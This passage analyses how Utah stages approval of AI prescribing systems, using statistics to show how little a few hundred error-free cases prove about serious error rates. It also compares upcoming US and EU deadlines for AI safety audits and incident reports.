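| Stage | Patients | Doctors' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors must approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
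| 3 | No number given | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor | |

The system can advance only if it agrees with the doctors 95% of the time, it causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the system must not have missed any "hard stop", a condition that requires it to hand the case to a person. It also mentions "hundreds of cases" before the second stage, whereas the company says 100 patients.

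The rule of three, the 3/n rule of thumb for trials without an injury, can also be used to estimate how high a system's serious error rate could be when testing has found no such errors. If a system makes a serious error at rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives r ≈ 3/n. After 100 cases without a serious error, the rate could still be up to about 3%, and after 500, up to about 0.6%.

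| True rate of serious errors | Chance of none in 100 cases | Chance of none in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.6% | 55% | 5% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 3% | 5% | Almost zero |

A system that makes a serious error in one case out of a hundred would have more than a one-in-three chance of getting through the first 100 patients without making any. Requiring a perfect record over more cases would also reject more systems that rarely make serious errors. A system with an error rate of one in a thousand would fail a 500-case test about 39% of the time.

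The first stage provides even less evidence about harm, because two doctors review each prescription before it reaches the patient. If no patient is hurt, the result reflects the AI and the doctors together. To judge the AI alone, the state should count the prescriptions that the doctors stopped and assess how harmful each would have been. If the 500 patients include the first 100, only 400 prescriptions will go out without prior approval, and finding no errors in those would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 0.75%.

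The agreement rate is also uncertain in a group this small. If the doctors agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be from about 89% to 98%. Agreement also doesn't show that patients' skin improves. To find that out, the state would need to compare these patients with patients who see a doctor in the usual way.

By the third stage, the monthly sample could easily miss errors that cause no visible side effect. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and six contain a serious error. Each has a one-in-ten chance of being sampled, so the sample would include none of the six in about 53% of months (0.9⁶).

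For mild acne, these limits seem acceptable. A wrong cream will usually cause irritation or do nothing, and the patient can stop using it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy likewise requires more evidence the worse an error would be and the harder it would be to undo. For a drug that could kill if the system chose wrongly, a state might want to rule out a fatal error rate above one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 cases without a death.

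The permission is easy to withdraw. The office's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months from launch and forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. The company must report a serious adverse event or critical failure to the state within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription. A major update to the AI should trigger a similar return to review, since 500 good cases on one model are weak evidence of how the next will perform.

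Utah's earlier pilot shows that the details of such a scheme need revising. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Doctors were to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. But 250 renewals across 192 drugs is little more than one per drug, so doctors could find no errors and still miss a dangerous fault with one of the drugs. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines needs its own 250 renewals before it can advance.

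ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state replied that doctors were still reviewing every case. After about three months, the pilot was still in its first phase. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the state had no robust evidence of benefit, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. It had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Checking safety before benefit protects patients, but it means the state could widen the permission before it knows whether the service is beneficial. The board now has a working group that reviews new proposals before the state approves them.

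### What current rules require, and when

AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to dates for some of these commitments, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). In the EU, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

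| Rule | What is due | When |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | 31 December 2026 |
| White House accord | Minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | A report on a powerful model's risks and safeguards | By release, then usually every six months for a developer's most capable models |
| EU Code of Practice | First report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
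| Utah pilots | Summary of safety data | Monthly |

Companies must hire people by the December deadline, so no study has to be ready by then. Evidence could still inform the January standards, but only about eight weeks remained as of 5 December.

| Channel | What it could deliver by 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Preprint | Results of an automated test on current models |
| Registered report | At best an approved plan, since even scheduled review needs six weeks' notice |
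| Rapid-cycle trial | One six-week cycle on a common outcome, if the service and its records already exist |
| Living systematic review | An update of an existing review, but probably not a new one |
| Practitioner reports | Specific faults for auditors to investigate |

None of the five could measure a rare harm in that time or repeat Active Site's eight-week trial, so the standards will have to rely mostly on existing evidence. They could still require companies to keep exact records of each model version, preserve old models for comparison and write down which results would make them tighten a safeguard.

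The EU's six-month cycle suits slower evidence better. Each update could include the latest large uplift trial and a living review that repeats its literature search every three months. The report due at release will still depend mainly on automated tests and a few weeks of work by outside experts, as SecureBio's did for GPT-6.2 Astra. For a hosted model, that evidence may be enough if the developer can act quickly on later results. An auditor could test the developer's speed by asking it to tighten a safeguard and measuring how long the change takes to reach every user.
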